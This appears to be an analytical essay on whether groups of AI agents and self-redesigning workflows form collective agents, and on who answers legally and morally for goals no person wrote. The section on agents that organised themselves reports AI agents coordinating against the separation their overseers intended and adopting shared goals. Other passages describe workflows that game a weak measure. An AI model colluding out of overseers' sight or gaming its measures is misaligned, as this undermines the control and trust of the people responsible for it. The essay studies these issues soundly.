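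Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based only on behaviour. They treat a group as an agent if one can successfully predict what it does by describing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

For a single agent, they start from a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. The agent responds rationally to U if, in every context c, it uses a strategy s that gives the highest expected utility:

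s ∈ arg max E[U | s′, c], over all available strategies s′

The context includes how the world works and what other agents do. To pass the test, an agent has to respond well to every context in the model, including those that never come up in practice.

Without further restrictions, anything counts as a utility maximiser. If U gives every outcome the number 5, all strategies are equally good, so a brick maximises its utility by lying on the ground. This description makes no false predictions about the brick, but only because it rules out no behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts.

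That excludes the brick but still allows some odd cases, such as a desk that used a different set of refund rules for each week's staff rota. The desk would pass because a constant utility function rates all the rules equally. An evaluator should therefore name the suspected goal before the test, and choose one that some possible behaviour would contradict.

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which compares a simple model with a detailed one, to get from many agents to one. The detailed model contains every agent in the group, while the simple model has one agent standing for all of them. The evaluator makes a change in the detailed model, such as altering how often refunds satisfy customers, and the matching change in the simple model. If both models give the same outcome probabilities for every change in an agreed set, the simple model is a valid abstraction, and the group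 behaves like one agent under those changes.

Their main example is an actor–critic learning system. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(r − y)², where r is the actual reward and y is the prediction, so it is highest when the prediction is accurate. Neither component has reward as its goal, but the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

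With invented numbers, the example could run as follows at the complaints desk. The actor offers customers with a broken heater either a refund or a replacement. After a refund, 20 per cent of customers end up with a working heater, compared with 70 per cent after a replacement. The reward is a satisfied customer. In winter, 90 per cent of customers with a working heater are satisfied, and 10 per cent of those without one. An accurate critic will predict these satisfaction rates:

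refund: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

replacement: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor therefore offers a replacement. Suppose that the two satisfaction rates swap in summer, because customers would rather have the money. The critic's predictions become:

refund: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

replacement: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

Now the actor offers a refund. A single agent whose goal was to satisfy customers would have made the same choice in both seasons. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any such probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

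Neither the actor nor the critic has that goal on its own. If the winter predictions stayed in place all summer, the actor would keep offering replacements, because it responds only to the predictions. The critic would do just as well if every customer were unhappy, as long as it predicted this correctly.

However, the single-agent model doesn't include the critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. An engineer who wanted to know whether a software update could break the desk would still need the detailed model.

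A shared goal doesn't guarantee that a group will pass the test. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new format for their notes. The result is worth 1 to both if they both use the old format, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would pick the new format. Two separate agents can get stuck with the old one if each takes the other's choice as fixed, because switching alone would lower the result from 1 to 0. If each correctly expects the other to adapt, both choose the new format and the pair behaves as one agent. So the manager can't turn the desk into a collective agent just by copying her request into every prompt.

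Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group approximates a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would not change.

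| Voting rule | Prediction error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that gives them the greatest total benefit. Theory guarantees that such a country acts like one agent, so this row mainly confirms that the method works. The median result is more informative because no such guarantee was available. Under the random dictator rule, a citizen chosen by lot decides for the country. Each dictator has a goal, but the country's goal can change with each draw, and treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change.

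The citizens were the same kind of people under all three rules, but the procedure for combining their choices differed. In a workflow, that procedure is part of the code that a designing program can rewrite.

### What adapts during the search

Jørgensen and colleagues built on an earlier test for individual agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

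Thermostats are a harder case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would keep turning it on whenever the room got cold, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends.

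Kenton and colleagues don't discuss self-designing workflows, so this example extends their test. Suppose the designing program has added its closing sentence because it makes customers stop replying. Then a newspaper mocks the sentence, and customers start writing back to protest.

If the search is still running, the share of silent customers falls, so other versions of the desk outscore this one and the outer loop drops the sentence. The system has changed its behaviour because its actions had different effects. If the manager has stopped the search and frozen the workflow, the prompt still requires the sentence, so the desk keeps using it even though it now provokes the replies it used to prevent.

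The result also depends on which change the evaluator tests and how much of the surrounding process counts as part of the system.

| System | Change | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen workflow | The sentence starts to provoke replies | No |
| Workflow, outer loop and measure | The sentence starts to provoke replies | Yes, the loop drops the sentence |
| Workflow, outer loop and measure | Silent customers become less satisfied | No, the score stays the same |
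| All of these and a manager who surveys customers | Silent customers become less satisfied | Yes, she replaces the measure |

So if anything here is an agent with the goal of keeping customers silent, it is the workflow together with its outer loop and measure. The workflow alone doesn't adapt to keep them silent, and adding the manager makes a larger system that pursues customer satisfaction instead.

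Kenton and colleagues have another test for whether an agent pursues something for its own sake. They break the link between that thing and its consequences, then check whether the agent still adapts to changes in it. Suppose fair refunds no longer affected whether customers wrote back. The outer loop would stop favouring versions that paid fair refunds, because fairness is only a means of keeping customers from writing back. The manager would presumably still want refunds to be fair. This test describes the difference between her goal and the system's more exactly than comparing her request with the score does.

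It also places the goal in the measure, which the manager chose, so even if the larger system is an agent, its goal came from her. If the designing program had also written the measure, the same test would still identify silence as the goal, but the evaluator couldn't learn from it who had chosen that goal.

ELITE relies on a language model's judgement instead of a score, so it can respond to an edit's unexpected effect on performance only if the model notices the problem in the code or an automatic check fails. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this is weaker evidence of a goal than a scored search provides, even though ELITE has more freedom to decide what counts as an improvement.

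The frozen desk isn't as inert as a thermostat either, because it contains language models. If a bank fault delayed refunds by three weeks and the order record showed this, the answering agent might recommend a replacement. It is unclear whether the test should count that as a change of policy or as the same fixed policy for turning text into replies. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model and none in another drawing of essentially the same model. The result depends on whether the drawing has separate variables for the rules that govern behaviour, and the method doesn't specify when to include them.

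The choice also matters for collectives. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose rules never respond to changes elsewhere can't form a non-trivial collective agent. That would rule out the frozen desk as such an agent if its language models count as following fixed rules, but perhaps not if they count as adapting to what they read.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also criticises Kenton and colleagues' algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. An evaluator can still use the idea behind it. She can change the effect of one action in a simulated desk, run both the frozen workflow and the search, and record which of them responds. The result will depend on the boundary she chose, so she should report both.

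### Ten agents guessing a number

Most of these arguments concern simple models or invented cases. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl looked for signs of a collective in groups of actual language-model agents. In the main experiments, ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know one another's guesses or the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

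To succeed at the game, the agents have to react differently from one another, for instance with some making large changes to their guesses while others barely change theirs. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents' guesses add up to 330. If every agent lowers its guess by 5, the total drops to 280, and if every agent then raises its guess by 5, the total returns to 330.

Riedl compared three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each:

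- The plain version contained only the rules of the game.
- The persona version also gave each agent a character, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values.
- The third version added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl then looked for synergy, which is information that the agents provide together but not separately. One of the tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; Vₜ₊₁)

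Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ is agent k's guess in that round, adjusted for its equal share of the target. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, which would no longer contain any real coordination between the agents.

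On this test, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. But the pooled results were highly significant, and corrected estimates of synergy were above zero under all three sets of instructions. The method therefore gives some evidence about groups of this kind in general, but a manager couldn't rely on it to determine whether her own group had become a collective.

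The instructions made a clearer difference to how the groups coordinated. The guesses of three agents, taken together, significantly predicted the group's later error only when the agents were instructed to think about others. Agents with personas were more likely to settle into different roles, and adding this instruction strengthened the effect. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

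But the better-coordinated groups didn't win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success on its own, although groups with both did better. Riedl acknowledges that the results come from a single task.

Riedl describes the groups given the third set of instructions as integrated, goal-directed units, but the evidence that they were integrated is better than the evidence that they had a goal of their own. The main measure of a group's state was its distance from the experimenters' target, so the analysis could show that agents coordinated around that target but was unlikely to detect a different goal. Riedl also cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since it arises in much simpler systems.

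Little more than an instruction to think about other agents changed how the group coordinated. In a self-designing workflow, the designing program could add that instruction simply because it raised a score. The group might then become more like a single agent, although nobody had decided that it should.

### Agents that organised themselves

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately during evaluations began exchanging messages and organised themselves into a group. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) interprets the records of what they did, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

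The agents developed conventions that nobody had given them. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work, and marked who owned a shared resource. A marker gained authority as more agents copied it. Grinbaum notes that the agents drew these conventions from the human text in their training data, which is where words like "veto" and "owner" came from.

Some agents also became coordinators and handed out tasks, which the recipients often delegated further. No single agent was in charge. When a coordinator disappeared, its information and projects passed to others, so the group's work outlasted any one member.

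Some agents risked ending their own runs early to produce information that would help the others. One agent committed to doing this and then asked for a delay. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's written reasoning ended with "We'll honor". Grinbaum warns against reading this as altruism or loyalty, and treats the written reasoning as the reasons the agent gave, which may differ from what caused its behaviour.

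Grinbaum calls this pattern self-transcendence. The agents' interactions produce an order that constrains them as if it came from outside, much as in queues and markets. An agent's original task alone would not explain why it gave up its run, because the reason came from a commitment made within the group. Grinbaum therefore suggests that "goal setting may shift" in a collective through its internal dynamics, which qualifies the usual view that AI systems don't define their own goals.

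Grinbaum denies, however, that the group was an agent in the way a corporation can be. Its properties amounted to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Members came and went, the group's boundaries were unclear, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. Pettit's rescuers on the beach also lacked such a procedure, but their group dissolved once the child was safe. This group's conventions and projects outlasted its members, which puts it somewhat closer to a group agent.

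One could reasonably reply that the goals were still human, because these were evaluations, in which people assign the tasks and normally decide what counts as success. If the shared project helped agents complete those tasks, it was an elaborate way to score well on criteria that people had set, much like the readability review that ADAS invented for a puzzle benchmark. Grinbaum doesn't discuss how the evaluations were scored, so this reply rests on an inference about what the agents were trying to achieve.

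The reply works well for conventions and roles, but less well for the agents that gave up their own runs. An agent that stops early to help others is less likely to complete its own task. Stopping would still raise scores overall if the information it shared helped enough other agents succeed, but then the agent was no longer pursuing only the task people had given it. People had set each agent a separate goal, and the agents had combined these into a shared one. This could count as specifying a human end or as goal displacement, depending on whether the people who set the tasks would have accepted the shared goal.

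An experiment based on Kenton and colleagues' test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could recreate the group in a harmless simulation, make the shared information useless for every agent's score, and tell the agents. If the agents then stopped making sacrifices for the group, the shared project had been a means to higher scores. If they kept honouring their commitments, the project would look more like a goal in its own right, although habits learned from human text could produce the same behaviour.

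We can't settle this from the existing records, because they cover only what the agents did under the original conditions. The records show that some agents obeyed the group's demands and others refused. This resembles the ability to adopt or reject a goal, which the adoption account requires, but the individual agents showed it, and Grinbaum's analysis doesn't show the group as a whole considering a goal and rejecting it.

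## Who is responsible for a goal that no person wrote

If a group of agents can't consider a goal and reject it, there is little point in blaming the group for pursuing a bad one. People then look for a person to answer for the goal, and they can easily confuse who authored it, who is to blame for it, and who is legally liable for it, meaning required to pay or face punishment. These roles don't always go together. A shop usually has to refund a customer whose heater arrived faulty in a sealed box, although the shop isn't to blame for the fault. A manager who secretly decides to ignore rude customers has authored a goal and deserves blame for it, but if no rude customer ever writes, she isn't liable for anything.

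### A machine that programs itself

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm caused by learning machines. On his account, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for what the machine normally does, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

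A machine that learns during use doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the absence is costly. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The wait also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

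He thinks newer programming methods widen the gap. A conventional programmer writes every line and can correct any of them. The designer of a neural network chooses its structure but can't read what it has learned. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the software, and the programmer creates "a machine that programs itself". ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine seem to belong with genetic programming, where the gap should be widest.

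Self-written workflows do narrow the responsibility gap in one respect, though, because people can read them. The complaints desk's closing sentence is in plain English, and the manager could read and delete it in a few seconds. Matthias is less worried about systems that store their knowledge in explicit symbols, because people can inspect and correct them. Reading is harder when there are forty edits or when an edit has a misleading description, but mostly because it then takes more time and skill.

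Matthias also argues that we need learning machines because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration. That argument doesn't excuse the shop, which already had a working complaints desk when it let a program redesign the desk.

### Acts that people can answer for

Nobody at the shop chose the closing sentence, but people chose the measure, started the search and put the winning version in front of customers. Each of these was an ordinary act by someone who had alternatives, so a person can be responsible for it even on Matthias's conditions. He comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls that a different point because it concerns the sale and not the half-hour wait. But blame for the sale may be enough. Almost everyone would blame someone who lit fireworks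 in a dry forest, even if that person couldn't foresee which tree would burn.

The comparison works only if people can foresee the general kind of harm, and with self-designing workflows they increasingly can. Kerr's example of the insurance clerks and DeepMind's examples of specification gaming are well known, so anyone who runs a search should expect some edits to raise the score in unwanted ways.

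Some harms are still hard to foresee. Before Shao and colleagues published their AFlow experiment, someone improving a programming workflow had little reason to expect that having it choose among three answers would lead it to write more malicious software. If the workflow had caused damage at that time, it might have been a real case of Matthias's responsibility gap.

### A fire after a polite reply

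Suppose a customer tells the redesigned complaints desk that her heater smells of burning. The answering agent politely asks for her order number and adds, "If we do not hear from you, we will consider the matter closed." She assumes the shop isn't worried and keeps using the heater. A week later, the heater sets fire to her kitchen, and repairs cost 8,000 euros. An assistant, following the manager's instructions, had started the search that produced the sentence about closing the matter and had switched on the winning version.

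| Party | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Businesses use the model for customer service | The model's training and the rules for its use |
| Author of the search program | Searches exploit weak measures | Warnings, default settings and whether a person must approve edits |
| Manager, who chose the measure | It counted every silent customer as a success | The measure, and whether anyone read the edits |
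| The shop | How much time the manager had for checking | Her workload, and whether to use self-redesign at all |
| Assistant, who used the search program | The score had risen | Whether to ask about the edits before switching the new version on |
| Customer, who used the desk | Her heater smelled of burning | Whether to write again or unplug the heater |

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Everyone listed in the table could say that someone else might have prevented the fire, but some were much better placed to prevent it.

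The model's developer was the furthest away. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, the code requires developers of general-purpose models to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks, which do not include a single kitchen fire. Whoever wrote the search program is more like the lift's manufacturer. They are hard to blame if the instructions warned that weak measures lead to bad edits, but much easier to blame if the advertising promised that nobody needed to check.

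The manager counts as the goal's author under the origin and function accounts, but not under the control account. Her lack of control doesn't clear her of blame, because she could easily have had more, and failing to take it may be what she did wrong. The assistant had less information and was following instructions, so he is less to blame.

If the shop gave the manager no time to read the edits, it shares the blame. Krook mentions a debated formula that counts conduct as negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is the benefit of taking the risk. Suppose reading forty edits would take two hours, so leaving them unread saves 60 euros. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them contributes to an 8,000-euro fire, P × L is 80 euros, and leaving them unread is negligent. If the chance is half a per cent, P × L is only 40 euros, and leaving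 them unread is not negligent. Nobody can estimate P well without reading any of the edits, which is a reason to read at least a sample.

The customer would probably claim against the shop or the heater's manufacturer. A court could decide whether the shop's reply was careless without first deciding who wrote the goal behind it.

### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an influential definition of an AI system. The 2019 version referred to "a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023, member countries changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system can now meet the definition even if no person defined its objectives.

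In explaining the change, the OECD cited a scientific consensus that objectives can be explicit, as when a developer programs them directly, or implicit. Implicit objectives can come from rules that a person wrote or from a system's ability to learn new objectives. For example, a self-driving car can follow traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired some of its objectives by imitating human text and others from human feedback on its answers.

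The OECD's explanation of its new definition weighs against the view that goal authorship passes to machines, though the definition alone might seem to support it. The OECD's *What is AI?* summarises the organisation's memorandum on the definition (OECD, 2024), including the point that the setting of an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development. This is the origin account of authorship in a very broad form. The OECD also accepts that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems, as a hyperagent does when it writes a robot's reward function. On this view, a machine can be the immediate source of a goal, but the goal still traces back to a person.

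That person may be too far removed from the goal to blame. The engineers who began developing the desk's language model had never heard of the shop. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition. It holds that humans are ultimately responsible, but lets each country decide which people that means.

### Self-rewriting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Because the intended purpose is defined by what the provider's documents state, it resembles what Perrow called an official goal, and a workflow can drift a long way from it in practice without any change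 to those documents.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. For high-risk systems that continue to learn during use, changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

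A shop's complaints desk probably isn't high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it, but recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. Suppose a designing program improves a workflow that screens job applications, and it measures success by the share of recommended applicants who get the job. The program adds a rule that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year, and the score rises. The rule excludes many people who have been ill or cared for children, so it could affect compliance with the Act's requirements on bias. Did the provider determine this change in advance?

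On a narrow reading, the provider did not determine the change in advance, because nobody had described the rule about employment gaps. On a broad reading, describing the search and what it can edit would be enough. But ADAS can write any Python function, so a provider could then claim to have determined almost any change in advance. It seems more sensible to require something in between, where the provider limits the edits and specifies tests that each new version must pass. The Act supports this reading by requiring the documentation to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

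The OECD also recommends automated tests during adaptation, because later changes can invalidate the assurances a developer gave at deployment. Such tests have limits, since most of the permission programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised passed every earlier test, then became unsafe when the rules changed.

It may also be unclear who made the change. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they substantially modify another company's system or repurpose it for a high-risk use. If the recruiter attached its own designing program to a finished product, the recruiter seems to have modified it. If the recruiter only switched on a redesign feature that came with the product, there is a good case that the provider made the change. Either way, the duties have to fall on a person or an organisation, because the Act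 doesn't list software among those who can become a provider.

The 2026 amendments, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, don't resolve these questions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes only the entry for safety components in the Act's list of definitions and adds two entries for company sizes, so "intended purpose" and "substantial modification" keep their original meanings. Its preamble describes changes to the conformity assessment rules but none to the exception for predetermined changes.

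The main high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A type of system that is lawfully on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. A system that rewrites itself might therefore lose its exemption without anyone at the provider deciding to change it.

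The Parliament and Council also clarified that when a new company becomes the provider of a system, the original company stops being its provider but must still share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original company had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly delayed the rules and left the Act too demanding. Because of the delay, courts may not have to interpret these rules for self-rewriting systems for several years.

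A regulator can fine a company for a breach, but the Act doesn't settle who should compensate a rejected applicant or who is morally to blame.

### Criminal intent across a chain of agents

Most serious crimes require intent, so what a person meant the agents to do matters more in criminal law. Krook analyses this mainly under UK law. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to help. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the agent isn't a legal person. If the people it hired didn't know what they were part of, nobody is criminally liable.

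Intent is harder to establish when the first agent creates others, which then create more. Krook argues that the user's instructions become more remote with each step, making intent and foreseeability "impossible". A developer can also say it couldn't foresee what so many agents would do together, especially if they run on models from several companies.

"Impossible" is too strong a word when it comes to intent. English law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others who don't know what they are doing. In a case Krook cites, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. By the same reasoning, a user who sets out to commit fraud still intends fraud if fifty agents carry it out. Krook's own table for the multi-agent case makes the user's liability depend on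 intent, however many agents there are.

A long chain makes intent harder to prove. Suppose two managers have workflows that falsely tell customers the law gives them no right to a refund. One manager had asked for fewer refunds by any means, and the other had asked for fewer repeat messages. A designing program wrote the false statement in both workflows, so no one can tell from the prompt which manager wanted to cheat customers. A prosecutor would need the original requests and evidence of what each manager did after learning of the statement. The version history that helps engineers find a displaced goal could therefore also help a court establish intent.

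Krook assesses 20 combinations of scenario and party, and finds the party clearly liable in one, not liable in nine, and possibly liable in the other ten, depending on knowledge, intent or negligence. But five of those nine involve the AI agent, which appears in every scenario and is never liable, so the count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. It would be better to check whether each scenario leaves at least one person liable. In the pyramid scheme, nobody is liable unless one of the hired people knew about the crime.

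Krook suggests several ways to close the gap. One draws on an Australian approach that finds a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. Under this approach, a shop might be reckless even if no individual was, for example if it ran a search for months with a measure that rewarded silence and gave nobody time to check the edits. Another is to treat the user like the keeper of a dangerous animal. Someone who released an agent known to be dangerous would be liable for the harm without proof of intent, so a court would not have to decide who wrote the agent's goal.

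The law could also make the collective itself liable. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) distinguishes legal agency from moral agency, so a non-human entity could have legal duties without being a proper target of blame. Companies already have legal duties. Fourie considers the question pressing because some recent unauthorised actions by AI systems have not been attributed to either the companies that developed them or individual developers.

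Krook doubts that punishing AI agents would work, because a user could start a new copy. He also discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could make contracts and pay fines. A complaints desk with its own funds could pay for the burnt kitchen, but its outer loop would still count silent customers as satisfied until a person changed the measure.
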